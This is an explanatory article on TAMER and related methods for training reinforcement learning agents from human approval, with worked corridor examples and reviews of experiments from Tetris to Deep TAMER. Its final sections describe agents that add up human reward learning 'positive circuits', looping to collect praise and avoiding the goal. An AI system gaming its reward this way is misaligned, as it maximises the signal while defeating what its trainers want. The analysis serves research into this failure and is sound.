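# Learning from corrective human feedback in reinforcement learning: TAMER and its limits when the reward is ambiguous

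## Teaching an agent by approval and correction: the setting and the basic terms

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program, or a robot that a program controls) learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn as much numerical reward as possible. Normally a programmer writes the rule that sets the reward, such as a point for winning a game or a penalty for a crash. In learning from human feedback, a person instead watches the agent and praises, scolds or corrects it, or says which of two attempts they liked better, and the agent adjusts its behaviour. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) described one of the best-known methods of this kind, TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"). TAMER treats each signal from the trainer as a label on what the agent has just done. Other researchers have interpreted the same signals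 differently, and an algorithm based on the wrong interpretation can learn behaviour that the trainer never wanted.

A trainer who only approves or disapproves needs little skill. According to Knox and Stone, the person has to observe the behaviour, judge its quality and send a signal that a computer can turn into a number. By contrast, someone who demonstrates a task must be able to do it, which rules out most people for flying a helicopter and nearly everyone for steering a robot with dozens of joints. Someone who gives advice must know why the agent went wrong.

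### States, rewards and values

At each time step, the agent is in a *state*, a description of its situation that covers everything relevant to its choice, and it takes an *action*. The world then moves to a new state, perhaps with some randomness, and the agent receives a *reward*, a single number. Researchers call this setting a Markov decision process, or MDP. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

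The running example is a corridor of three cells, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right, with a goal just beyond cell 3. The agent can move left or right, one cell at a time. If it moves left in cell 1, it hits a wall and stays where it is. The true reward is −1 for each move, and the run ends when the agent reaches the goal.

A task that ends in this way and then starts again is *episodic*, while one that goes on without a break is *continuing*. Knox and Stone (2014) explain in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that the two differ partly in which behaviour gets credit for a reward. In a continuing task, any reward may be partly due to everything the agent did before it, but in an episodic task, rewards that come after an episode ends do not count in judging the agent's behaviour during that episode.

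The agent tries to maximise its *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come. A *discount factor*, written γ (gamma) and lying between 0 and 1, shrinks the later ones:

$$\text{return} = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

With γ = 1, a reward a hundred steps away counts as much as an immediate one. An agent with γ = 0 is *myopic*, meaning that only the immediate reward counts. An agent that walks straight from cell 1 to the goal has a return of −3 if γ = 1, −1.75 if γ = 0.5, and −1 if γ = 0. The true reward doesn't help a myopic agent choose between moves, because every move gives an immediate reward of −1, whatever its direction.

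Most algorithms work with estimates of future return, which go by the name of value functions. The *state value* V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Subtracting one from the other gives the *advantage*:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) describes the advantage as measuring whether an action turns out better or worse than expected. A star marks values for the best possible policy, as in V\*, Q\* and A\*. Since no action can beat the best one, A\* is never above zero.

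In the corridor the best policy is to move right every time. With γ = 1 it yields these values:

| Cell | V\* | Q\* of moving right | Q\* of moving left | A\* of moving right | A\* of moving left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −3 | −4 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | −2 | −2 | −4 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −3 | 0 | −2 |

Moving left from cell 3 gives a reward of −1 and puts the agent in cell 2, two steps from the goal, so Q\* is −1 − 2 = −3. The value of cell 3 is −1, so the advantage of moving left is −3 − (−1) = −2. The advantage is minus the number of wasted steps, here one out and one back. Bumping against the wall in cell 1 wastes only one step, so its advantage is −1.

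The ordinary advantage, without the star, depends on the agent's policy. If the agent flips a coin at every step, it needs on average 12 steps to reach the goal from cell 1, 10 from cell 2 and 6 from cell 3, so the state values are −12, −10 and −6. A move right from cell 2 gives a reward of −1 and leads to a cell whose value is −6, so its action value is −7 and its advantage is +3. The same move has an advantage of zero for an agent that always goes right.

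### A decision process without a reward

Everything so far assumes that somebody has written the reward function, which determines which policies are optimal in an MDP. Knox and Stone wanted the trainer alone to determine this, so they used an MDP\R, which is an MDP with everything except the reward function R. The term comes from Abbeel and Ng's earlier research on learning from demonstrations.

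They state the remaining problem as follows. The agent receives a sequence of states and chooses an action in each. A person who understands some measure of performance watches and occasionally sends a positive or negative number that is "correlated with" their assessment of what the agent recently did. The agent must use these numbers to find the best policy it can, as judged by the person's measure, which it never sees. "Correlated with" is vague, so the number might grade a single action, what that action makes possible later, or the agent's progress since the previous day.

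In the corridor, the trainer wants the agent to reach the goal quickly. They press +1 each time it moves right and −0.5 each time it moves left. The agent learns only from these presses. The penalty of 1 per step remains only as a measure an outsider could use to grade the result.

### Approving, correcting, preferring

A dog owner who says "good dog" when the dog sits is giving *evaluative feedback*, a signal of approval or disapproval of what the learner just did. The signal depends on the action taken and does not show whether a better action was available. A dog that hears only "no" must still find out by trial what it should have done.

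A driving instructor who reaches over and turns the wheel is giving a *correction*, which says or shows what the learner should have done instead. A correction is more informative than approval or disapproval because it identifies the right action, but the instructor must know that action and supply it in time.

A dance teacher who watches two run-throughs and picks the second has expressed a *preference*, a judgement that one piece of behaviour is better than another. The teacher doesn't have to say how good either run-through was or which step made the difference. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* that judging whole stretches of behaviour takes far fewer signals than judging single actions, but each signal may take more time and thought because the teacher has to watch two stretches and compare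 them.

Feedback also comes through different channels. Poole and Lee separate explicit feedback, such as a button press or a spoken word, from implicit feedback, which a computer picks up from a face or a tone of voice. They add a further category, intrinsic feedback, for biological signals that people give off without meaning to, such as a pattern of brain activity that follows within about half a second when someone sees a mistake. Unlike a button press, this brain activity isn't a message the trainer decided to send, and it is even harder to tell what it means about the action.

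### What the trainer wants and what the algorithm maximises

Knox and Stone give the example of a woman who teaches a robot to come to her by rewarding every action that brings it closer and withholding reward otherwise. Her *task objective*, what she wants done and will ultimately judge the robot by, is for it to reach her. The robot's *learning objective*, the quantity its algorithm maximises, might be the expected sum of all the reward she will ever give it. The robot has no access to the task objective, and she probably doesn't know the learning objective, which the designer chose.

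An agent can be judged by how well it maximises its learning objective and by how well the outcome serves the task. It can do well by one measure and badly by the other. In the corridor, the trainer's task objective is a quick arrival. A designer could have the agent maximise the next press, the sum of all future presses, or that sum discounted at γ = 0.9, and the presses alone give no reason to prefer any of these.

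The gap would matter less if the feedback identified a single reward function, but it usually does not. A reward is *underspecified* when several reward functions fit the same feedback but can lead to different behaviour. For example, approval for moves to the right fits both a reward of −1 for every step before the goal and a positive reward for moving right. If the goal were moved to the left end of the corridor, the agent would go left under the first reward and right under the second. More presses in the original corridor would not distinguish the two, however many the trainer gave. A formal theory of such ambiguity now covers far more general cases.

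### Robot dogs and a chat-room agent

People were training machines by approval before TAMER, and some borrowed directly from animal trainers. *Robotic clicker training* (Kaplan, Oudeyer and Kubinyi, 2002) proposed training AIBO, Sony's four-legged robot, the way professionals train dogs and dolphins. In clicker training, the animal first learns over some 20 to 50 repetitions that a click means a treat is coming. The trainer can then use the click to mark each small step towards the desired behaviour, and gives the treat only when the animal performs the complete behaviour.

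The patent *Training of autonomous robots* describes a lesson in which a trainer taught a robot to dig. The word "good" served as the click, and "Bravo!" or a pat on the head as the treat. The robot's designers had mapped its behaviours and the likely transitions between them, and when the robot heard "good", it tried a behaviour close by on that map. It sat, and the trainer said "good". It pushed with both front legs, and the trainer said nothing. It raised its left front leg as if to wave hello, which was closer to digging, and the trainer said "good" again. Then it dug, and the trainer said "Bravo!" and added the command word. The inventors had earlier tried waiting for the robot to do the right thing by chance and then naming it, but with a large repertoire the wait was too long.

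After the lesson, the robot could not tell whether the new word meant "dig" or "sit, wave, then dig". Its inventors therefore had it perform the whole sequence on the next command and, if no treat followed, try shorter ones, possibly until only the last act was left. The ambiguity is a small example of underspecification, and it is easy to resolve because there are few candidate meanings and the trainer is present to rule them out. It is unclear how far the technique would extend. Knox and Stone observe that neither this work nor a similar project by Blumberg and colleagues with a simulated dog measured success against an explicit standard.

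Cobot was a software agent that ran in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where users chat and act by typing verbs. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues gave it nine actions to take on its own initiative, including proposing a topic, introducing two users to each other, starting a word game called a roll call, and staying silent. Every few minutes it picked one. Users could type "reward" or "punish", and the designers also counted verbs that people already used in play, such as "hug" and "spank", at a lower weight. These signals served as the reward for a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which credited each signal to the latest action and passed some of the credit back to earlier ones. Because users' tastes differ, Cobot learned separately for each user and mixed the results according to who was in the room.

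Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions of this kind and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one for every twenty actions. Most users lost interest quickly, and 218 of them gave twenty signals or fewer. For the great majority, Cobot's learned policy stayed close to random. Among the few who persisted, one user, whom Isbell and colleagues call User M, gave feedback 594 times and clearly liked roll calls. Cobot's policy for that user came to choose them with probability 0.99. User S gave feedback only 69 times, but the probability that Cobot would choose that user's favourite action, remarking on the mood of the room, still rose from 0.11 to 0.38.

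Yet Cobot's average reward fell over the five months, which in an ordinary application would be a sign of failure. Isbell and colleagues suggest that users' tastes drifted as the novelty wore off, and that satisfied users stopped giving feedback. They call the records of User M and User S strong evidence for the second explanation, because both gave less feedback even as Cobot came to match their preferences. But two users are a small sample, and boredom could have produced the same decline. Under either explanation, the total reward from users, which the algorithm was trying to increase, no longer tracked how well Cobot did what they liked.

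The designers of these early systems also discounted future rewards more heavily than usual. When a programmer writes the reward function, the discount factor γ is rarely below 0.9. Knox and Stone found that Cobot's designers had used 0.7, at which a reward ten actions away keeps less than 3 per cent of its weight, and that Thomaz and Breazeal had used 0.75 for an agent that people trained in a simulated kitchen. Nobody had noted or explained this pattern before.

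A low discount factor makes more sense for some kinds of feedback than for others. If each press gives part of the reward, the agent should add up the presses over time. If the trainer has already considered where an action leads, the press already accounts for later consequences, and adding future feedback to it would count them twice. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction between methods that treat evaluative feedback as reward and methods that treat it as something more like a value.

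The corridor example shows that a human signal can be interpreted in several ways. The agent moves right from cell 2 and the trainer presses +1. The true reward for that step is −1, its optimal action value is −2, its optimal advantage is 0, and its advantage for an agent that chooses its moves by coin flip is +3. A trainer's scale is arbitrary, so the sizes need not match, but even the signs differ. An algorithm therefore has to assume which of these quantities, if any, the press measures.

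## TAMER: feedback as a direct label on the action

TAMER assumes that when a trainer presses a button to give feedback on an action, that feedback reflects their full judgment of the action, including its later consequences. Knox and Stone (2008) therefore designed the agent to choose the next action it expects the trainer to approve of most, without considering approval for later actions.

Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, illustrate the idea with checkers. The reward is usually zero until the game ends, so the learner has to work out which of its many moves deserve the credit or the blame, a problem called *credit assignment*. A person watching the same game may scold the agent soon after a move that loses no piece, because they can see the trouble it will lead to. This feedback removes most of the credit assignment problem, and the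 agent can use supervised learning. It learns from examples that pair a state and an action with a number from the trainer, and predicts the number for new pairs, much as a spam filter learns from emails that people have marked.

This makes a press closer to an action value than to a reward. Knox and colleagues assume only that feedback reflects what the trainer believes about an action's long-term effects, not that the trainer computes a discounted sum. They offered this assumption as a conjecture that nobody had tested directly, and the main evidence for it was that TAMER worked.

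### The algorithm

Write H(s, a) for the feedback the trainer would give to action a in state s. The agent never sees this function, so it learns an estimate, Ĥ(s, a), the *human reward model*. At every time step the agent does the following:

1. It reads h, the sum of the trainer's presses since the previous step.
2. If h is not zero, it computes the error, h − Ĥ(s, a), for the action it has just taken, and adjusts the model to make the error smaller.
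3. It observes the new state.
4. It predicts the feedback for each available action and takes the action with the highest prediction.

If the model is a simple table with one entry per state and action, the adjustment in the second step is

$$\hat H(s,a) \leftarrow \hat H(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(h - \hat H(s,a)\bigr)$$

where α, the step size, is a small positive number that sets how far one press moves the estimate.

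Suppose that α is 0.5, every entry starts at zero, and the agent is in cell 2 of the corridor. The two moves tie, and the agent happens to pick left. The trainer presses −0.5, so the entry for moving left from cell 2 falls to −0.25. The next time the agent is in cell 2, moving right has the higher prediction, 0 against −0.25, so the agent moves right. The trainer presses +1 and that entry rises to 0.5, so after two presses the agent has learned to move right from cell 2.

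A table won't work for a game like Tetris, which has more than 2²⁰⁰ possible boards. Knox and Stone instead summarised the board in 22 numbers, or *features*, such as the height of each column and the number of holes (empty squares with a block somewhere above them). They described each placement of a piece by how it would change those numbers, and predicted the feedback as a weighted sum of the changes. When a trainer scolds a placement that leaves a hole, the weight on holes drops, so the agent predicts worse feedback for leaving holes, even on boards it has never seen. The scolding also changes the weights on the other features that changed in the same move, and later feedback has to correct any errors this causes.

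TAMER is closely related to ordinary reinforcement learning. On a web page that accompanies the 2009 paper, Knox and Stone explain how to convert Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm that learns action values from reward, into TAMER. The programmer sets the discount factor γ to 0, replaces the reward with the trainer's signal, has the agent always take the action with the highest predicted value, and turns off the mechanism (the λ in the name) that passes credit back to earlier steps. The agent updates its model only when there is a signal, and a smaller step size may help. With γ at 0, an action's value is the immediate feedback it is likely to receive, so the reward model is also the value function.

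This simplicity makes more work for the trainer. A myopic agent can store which actions its trainer approves of but not the goal they serve, and Knox and Stone concede that the trainer must "micromanage" it. If the goal moved to the left end of the corridor, a trained TAMER agent would keep walking right until the trainer gave it negative feedback in each cell. An agent that planned ahead with the learned model might find the new route by itself, but planning has its own difficulties.

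### Why rough predictions are enough

A few dozen presses with a small step size will not bring Ĥ anywhere near the trainer's true H. With α at 0.01, one press of +1 for moving right and one of −0.5 for moving left leave predictions of 0.01 and −0.005. The agent behaves correctly all the same, because it only compares actions with one another. Knox and Stone state the condition as follows, for any two actions in the same state:

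$$\hat H(s,a_1) > \hat H(s,a_2) \iff H(s,a_1) > H(s,a_2)$$

An agent that acts greedily on Ĥ then follows the same policy as one that acts greedily on H. The condition is slightly stricter than necessary, since only the top-ranked action in each state has to match. Whether moving right from cell 1 scores higher than moving right from cell 3 does not affect the policy.

This helps to explain a failure early in TAMER's development. When Knox and colleagues modelled feedback as a function of the state alone, the agent learned almost nothing. To teach a policy through such a model, the trainer would have to rank all the states correctly, which is very hard even in a small task. When the model includes actions, the trainer only has to rate the best action in each state highest. Even that may be more than trainers need, because Knox and colleagues observed that most have no single policy in mind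 and are content with any that they consider good enough.

The ordering can still go wrong if the trainer's standards change. Someone teaching a dog to touch a circle on a wall will first praise it for approaching the wall, then only for touching the wall, then only for touching it higher up. Knox and colleagues expected trainers to raise their standards for agents in the same way, so they recommended learning methods that give recent examples more weight. Updating the model a little after each press does this, because newer presses gradually override the effect of older ones.

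TAMER also leaves out deliberate exploration. Most reinforcement learning agents sometimes take a random action in case it turns out better than expected. A TAMER agent can usually do without this, because the trainer's disapproval lowers the prediction for a bad action below that of some alternative, which the agent then tries, as it did in cell 2. Knox and Stone found this sufficient in both of their test tasks. It fails when the trainer doesn't know about a better action and praises a merely decent one. The decent action's prediction stays highest, so the agent never tries the better action and the trainer never sees it.

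### Which action did the trainer mean?

In Tetris, pieces fell slowly enough for a trainer to judge each placement before the next. Many tasks run faster. In Mountain Car, a simulation of an underpowered car in a valley, the agent chose an action about every 150 milliseconds, so it had already chosen several more by the time a trainer reacted to one.

Knox and Stone handled the delay with a probability distribution f over the time between an action and the press that responds to it. They assumed that each press targets a single time step, and gave every recent step a share of the credit equal to the probability that it was the target. For a step that began tᵢ seconds before the press and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it, the credit is

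$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

Drawing on a psychologist's measurements of how fast people respond in visual search tasks, they assumed that nobody reacts in under 0.2 seconds. For Mountain Car they treated every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely, which makes f equal to 2.5 per second in that range and zero elsewhere. If a press arrives just as a step ends, the last four steps get these credits:

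| Step, in seconds before the press | Time inside the 0.2–0.6 range | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 to 0 | none | 0 |
| 0.30 to 0.15 | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| 0.45 to 0.30 | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| 0.60 to 0.45 | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

The credits add up to 1. The agent multiplies each step's features by that step's credit and adds up the results. It then predicts the feedback from this sum and uses the error to correct the weights.

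In the corridor at the same speed, suppose the agent moves right from cell 1, right from cell 2, left from cell 3, and right again from cell 2, at which point the trainer's −0.5 for the left move arrives. The left move gets a credit of 0.25, and the two moves to the right before it get 0.375 each. With a step size of 0.1 and all predictions at zero, the prediction for the left move falls by 0.0125, while the predictions for the two good moves fall by more, about 0.019 each. Over a longer session, the trainer also approves of the good moves, and their predictions recover. Knox and Stone expected errors from the single-target assumption to be small, but they did not measure them.

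They also considered a gamma distribution, which rises quickly and then tails off, much like the distribution of human reaction times. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) describes a version of TAMER that learns from recorded spoken feedback and still uses such a curve to assign credit.

TAMER credits feedback to earlier actions, and no distribution over past delays can handle a trainer who reacts to what the agent is about to do. An owner who shouts "No!" at a dog staring at a cupcake wants to stop the dog from eating it. Knox and colleagues cite evidence that people also give software this kind of feedback. When Thomaz and Breazeal let trainers attach rewards to objects in their simulated kitchen, 15 of 18 rewarded a bowl or tray that the agent faced but had not yet touched. For the Mountain Car experiment, Knox and Stone told the trainers not to respond to actions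 that hadn't happened yet.

### When the trainer is silent

When the trainer gives no feedback, the 2009 algorithm leaves its model unchanged and the agent continues acting. A trainer who presses no key may have looked away, or may have left satisfied with the result, so the lack of feedback does not necessarily mean that the latest action was mediocre.

Some later versions of TAMER do learn from steps without feedback. In the algorithm that Knox and Stone used for their 2014 experiments on discounting, every step starts with a label of 0, and each press adds its share of credit to the labels of recent steps. The model learns from a step's label once the step is too old to receive more credit, so a step without feedback counts as an action that the trainer rated zero. For another analysis in the same article, they went back to updating the model only when there was feedback.

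The choice matters most once the trainer stops giving feedback. Suppose the prediction for moving right from cell 2 has reached 1 and the trainer, satisfied, goes silent. Under the 2009 rule, the prediction stays at 1. If silence counts as zero and the step size is 0.5, it falls to 0.5, then 0.25, and so on. The agent still goes right if earlier scolding has left the prediction for moving left below zero. But if the trainer only gave praise, the prediction for moving left is zero, and the gap between the two predictions shrinks towards nothing. However, learning from silence can correct the stray blame described above, because predictions for good moves that nobody scolds rise back towards zero.

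A TAMER agent needs feedback to improve, so several researchers have tried to get trainers to give more of it. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues had 51 people train Tetris agents and showed some of the trainers extra information. Trainers who saw a chart of the agent's uncertainty about its moves gave the most feedback, but their agents played worse than those of trainers who saw the plain display. Trainers who saw a chart of the agent's past scores also gave more feedback, and their agents played better. Li and colleagues suggest that people try to improve whichever measure they are shown, which would make the amount of feedback a poor guide to its quality.

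### The first experiments: Tetris and Mountain Car

Nine people trained Tetris agents, five of them well versed in artificial intelligence and four with no background in computer science. They pressed one key for approval and another for disapproval, several times for emphasis. After practice runs, each trained a fresh agent, which cleared 65.89 lines per game on average by its third game. Knox and Stone set this beside published results for agents that learned from the game's score:

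| Method | Lines at game 3 | Lines at peak | Games to peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy policy search | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The last two methods are forms of policy search, which tries out many policies and keeps the ones that score well, without estimating values. TAMER improved quickly, while these methods needed hundreds of games to start improving but eventually played thousands of times better than TAMER.

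The learning method, rather than the trainers' judgement, may have set that ceiling. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought the agent could not get any better. Knox and Stone suspected the method because some of the policy search programs scored far higher with the same kind of weighted sum over similar features. They blamed the fixed step size, and also suggested that 22 features might be enough to express an excellent policy but too few to predict a person's feedback.

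The 2009 paper also says that TAMER "clearly does not unlearn" in Tetris, whereas comparable methods got much worse after their peak. One of them cleared about 42 lines by its third game but had lost the skill by its fifth. However, a footnote explains that the evidence for TAMER's stability came from training by one of the two authors. The other trainers had mostly stopped giving feedback by then, so their agents were no longer learning and could not have unlearned anything. TAMER did forget when it was used on a robot some years later.

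Knox and Stone used Mountain Car to test TAMER on a fast-paced task. The car is too weak to drive straight up the hill to its goal, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. Each time step scores −1, but the TAMER agents never saw this score. Nineteen people each trained three agents for 20 episodes, with the first run as practice. Knox and Stone also ran two versions of Sarsa(λ) that learned from the score, one tuned to do well over the first 3 episodes and the other over 20. On average, the TAMER agents beat the first version throughout and the second for the first five episodes, after which it caught up. Agents trained by the five best trainers outperformed both versions, while those trained by the five worst did somewhat worse than the version tuned for 20 episodes. The four trainers without a computing background did as well as the other fifteen, or slightly better.

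The comparison favored Sarsa(λ) in one way, because tuning it took at least fifty rounds of trial runs that its learning curve leaves out. The comparison also exaggerated the gap between trainers, because Knox and Stone picked the best and worst five by their results in all three runs, including the two runs shown, so some of the gap must be luck. With nine trainers in one task and nineteen in the other, results such as the good performance of four non-programmers are only suggestive.

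Knox and Stone's published instructions to trainers limit the conclusions further. They told trainers which score would be used to judge the agent, and in Tetris they offered a prize of vodka or a meal for the best result. In Mountain Car, they had participants from the field drive the car themselves until they knew what a near-optimal strategy looked like. These participants could already do the task, so their results provide little evidence about trainers who can only judge it. The experiments show that briefed, motivated people can quickly pass on what they know to a TAMER agent, but not that people who follow their own inclinations give the kind of feedback TAMER assumes. Knox and Stone also did not compare TAMER with an agent that received the same presses and added them up over time, which would have directly tested the claim that a press is a complete judgment of an action.

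### Deep TAMER and what came after

A weighted sum of hand-picked features doesn't work when the agent sees only the pixels of a screen. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues replaced the sum with a deep neural network and tested it on the Atari game Bowling. The agent sees the two latest images of the screen, 51,200 numbers in all, about 20 times a second. It can move the bowler up or down, release the ball, or do nothing, and it can make the ball curve once on its way to the pins.

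Fifteen minutes of key presses provide far too little data to train a large network from scratch. Warnell and colleagues therefore trained the first half of the network beforehand, without human feedback. It learned to compress images from random play into 100 numbers, from which a separate network could rebuild the images. Only the small second half had to learn during the session. They updated it immediately after each key press, and also stored every signal, about 1,000 in a typical session, so that they could retrain on stored examples every ten steps.

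They kept the idea of spreading credit over recent steps but changed the formula. For each recent state and action, the network tries to minimise

$$w\,\bigl[\hat H(s,a) - h\bigr]^2$$

where w is the probability that the trainer meant that step. Each candidate step thus moves towards the full value of the press, with a strength that depends on w. The assumed delay was anywhere from 0.2 to 4 seconds, so a single press labelled around 76 successive frames with equal weight. This is a very blunt label, and it probably helps that little changes in Bowling from one frame to the next.

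Nine people each played two games, practised training for ten minutes, and then trained a new agent for fifteen. On average, the agents overtook their trainers' scores after seven minutes and had passed a professional game tester's by the end. Six of the nine trainers produced an agent that bowled better than they did. Five other people trained the original TAMER on the same images without success. Double DQN and A3C, two leading reinforcement learning algorithms, also failed within fifteen minutes. Warnell and colleagues note that several such methods score only 35 to 70 points out of a possible 270 even after days of training.

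The bowling result is the best evidence that judging a task can be easier than doing it, and that an agent can outperform its teacher. But it comes from a single game that favours human feedback. The score arrives only after the ball has hit the pins, so an ordinary learner gets little information, while a person can see at once whether the bowler is standing in a sensible place. The original TAMER failed at the game, but it lacked the deep model, the pre-trained network and the store of old feedback signals, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

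Deep TAMER is now mainly a baseline for newer methods. It picks an action by comparing predictions for every option, which is impossible when the action is continuous, such as a steering angle. *CREW* (2024) gives an algorithm for such cases, in which a second network learns to propose the action, with a little random noise for exploration. *GUIDE* (2024) uses a strengthened algorithm of this kind as its baseline. In GUIDE's own method, the trainer rates the agent continuously and the algorithm treats the ratings as reward to be accumulated, which abandons TAMER's central assumption. A model trained on the ratings supplies them after the trainer leaves. According to *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), this approach has given better results on difficult visual tasks. Because a trainer's standards drift, a rating of 0.6 early in a session may not mean the same as 0.6 later. Pref-GUIDE therefore converts ratings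 given close together in time into statements that one moment was better than another.

The idea behind TAMER has lasted better in the literature than the algorithm. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists TAMER and Deep TAMER as the standard examples of "reward replacement", where predicted human feedback replaces a task reward. According to the survey, the main theoretical lesson of this research is that human feedback is not a reward in the MDP sense. Knox and Stone had already argued this in 2009.

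### What the trainer has to get right

TAMER works as intended only if the trainer foresees the consequences of an action, judges the action independently of how the agent has been behaving, and sees what the agent is responding to.

Trainers need foresight in Mountain Car because the car often has to drive away from the goal in order to reach it. A trainer who approved only of movement towards the goal would teach the car to stall halfway up the hill. The participants who had driven the car first knew that moving away could be right. It is unsettled whether people usually judge actions with this foresight. In *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations*, Karalus and Lindner (2021) extended TAMER so that a trainer can add which action would have been better. They note that it is still unclear which assumption about feedback suits people best. Their own experiments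 cannot settle this because the trainer was a program that had already mastered each task.

The second condition is built into the notation, since H(s, a) depends only on the state and action, not on the agent's recent performance. Yet Knox and colleagues predicted that trainers would reward improvement and punish decline. The Tetris instructions encouraged this by advising trainers to scold more often if the agent wasn't doing something they wanted, then reward the desired move heavily when it appeared. A trainer who follows this advice gives the same move a large reward when it is rare and perhaps none once it is routine. Giving more weight to recent feedback lets the model follow such changes, but the model will then rate the move as worse, when the trainer has only come to expect it.

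*Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, by Knox, Stone and Breazeal, describes training Nexi, a wheeled robot, to respond to an object that the trainer moved around the room. Nexi learned five behaviours, including approaching the object and keeping a conversational distance from it. Nearly all the failed sessions failed because the trainer and robot were working from different information. When the object left the range of the tracking cameras, the robot kept acting on its last known position. The trainer, unaware of this, gave negative feedback for moves that were right given what the robot could sense. There was also a short delay between the robot choosing to turn and starting to turn, so feedback could be applied to the wrong action. Making actions longer and adding an alarm for lost tracking solved most of these problems. Knox, who knew TAMER better than anyone, was the only trainer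 in the study.

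## Feedback as reward to be added up: why agents learn to avoid the goal

TAMER uses the human reward model only to choose the next action. A designer can also treat the model's predictions as an ordinary reward function and have the agent maximise their discounted sum. With a discount factor γ of 0, this is the same as TAMER, but with γ close to 1 the agent can accept negative feedback now to get more positive feedback later. The agent might also need less teaching, since a trainer could reward it for reaching the goal and let it work out the route.

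Agents that treat human feedback as reward to be added up often learn to avoid the goal. People praise more than they scold, so an agent collects more approval by continuing than by reaching the goal, which ends the feedback.

### Trainers praise more than they scold

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), 18 people tried to teach Sophie, a simulated robot in a kitchen, to bake a cake, and all but one succeeded. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states. Trainers gave feedback on a scale from −1 to 1 by dragging the mouse up for positive or down for negative. Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates action values by trial and error.

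On average, 69.8 per cent of the rewards were positive. Thomaz and colleagues first thought this was because Sophie improved and so earned more praise. But the bias was already there in the first quarter of training, when Sophie still did most things wrong. According to Knox and Stone, 16 of the 18 trainers gave more positive than negative rewards in that quarter.

People may have treated Sophie as a pupil who needed encouragement. Several said in interviews that they expected her to learn better from positive feedback. When Thomaz and Breazeal later gave trainers a separate button for encouragement, they used the ordinary feedback channel less for that purpose, which supports this explanation. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that trainers stopped giving negative feedback because it seemed to have no effect. A Q-learning agent often doesn't change its behavior immediately after a negative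 reward, so a trainer may think it hasn't registered the feedback.

Knox and Stone call this tendency *reward positivity* and found it in their own data too. They added up the positive and negative feedback from 27 people who had trained TAMER agents on Tetris and 19 who had trained them on Mountain Car. The positive total was larger for 45 of the 46 trainers, and the two totals were equal for the other. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game, and in many cases averaged less than one, gave more positive feedback than negative.

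A robot's looks may add to the bias toward positive feedback. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) showed 14 people recordings of a robot arm moving a soft toy. Half the recordings showed successes and half showed clear failures. A tablet served as the robot's face and displayed either large, low-set eyes, like a baby's, or small, high-set eyes. Participants pressed one key for approval and another for disapproval. They gave 2.65 times as much positive as negative feedback to the baby-faced robot and 1.71 times as much to the other. The difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.061, one-sided), and the robot's gripper broke partway through the study, so the result justifies a larger experiment but not a firm conclusion.

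Eggers and colleagues also tried to remedy this with a version of TAMER that randomly turns some praise into blame when a trainer praises too many bad actions. The program uses a reward function for the task to recognise bad actions, but a designer who has such a function needs the trainer much less.

### A positive circuit in the corridor

Suppose the model has learned the corridor trainer's feedback exactly, +1 for a move right and −0.5 for a move left, and the agent is in cell 3. If it moves right, it enters the goal, receives +1, and the run ends. If it moves left, it receives −0.5 and lands in cell 2, where it can move right for +1 and return to cell 3. This loop takes two steps and earns 0.5, and the agent can repeat it forever.

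Write L for the value of doing so. After one loop the agent is in cell 3 again with the same prospects, two steps later, so

$$L = -0.5 + \gamma + \gamma^2 L, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad L = \frac{\gamma - 0.5}{1-\gamma^2}$$

Looping is worth more than the goal when L is greater than 1, which happens once γ passes about 0.82:

| γ | Entering the goal from cell 3 | Looping between cells 3 and 2 | What the agent does |
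|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.39 | enters the goal |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.11 | loops |
| 0.99 | 1 | 24.62 | loops |

Neither the trainer nor the planning agent has made a mistake here. Every press has the right sign, and a TAMER agent with the same model would walk straight to the goal. The planning agent loops because looping maximises its learning objective.

Knox and Stone call a loop of behaviour a *positive circuit* if its predicted human reward adds up to more than zero. With no discounting (γ = 1), one reachable positive circuit is enough to keep the agent from the goal, because repeating it earns unlimited total reward, while the reward for reaching the goal is finite. With γ below 1, repeating the circuit must also be worth more than reaching the goal.

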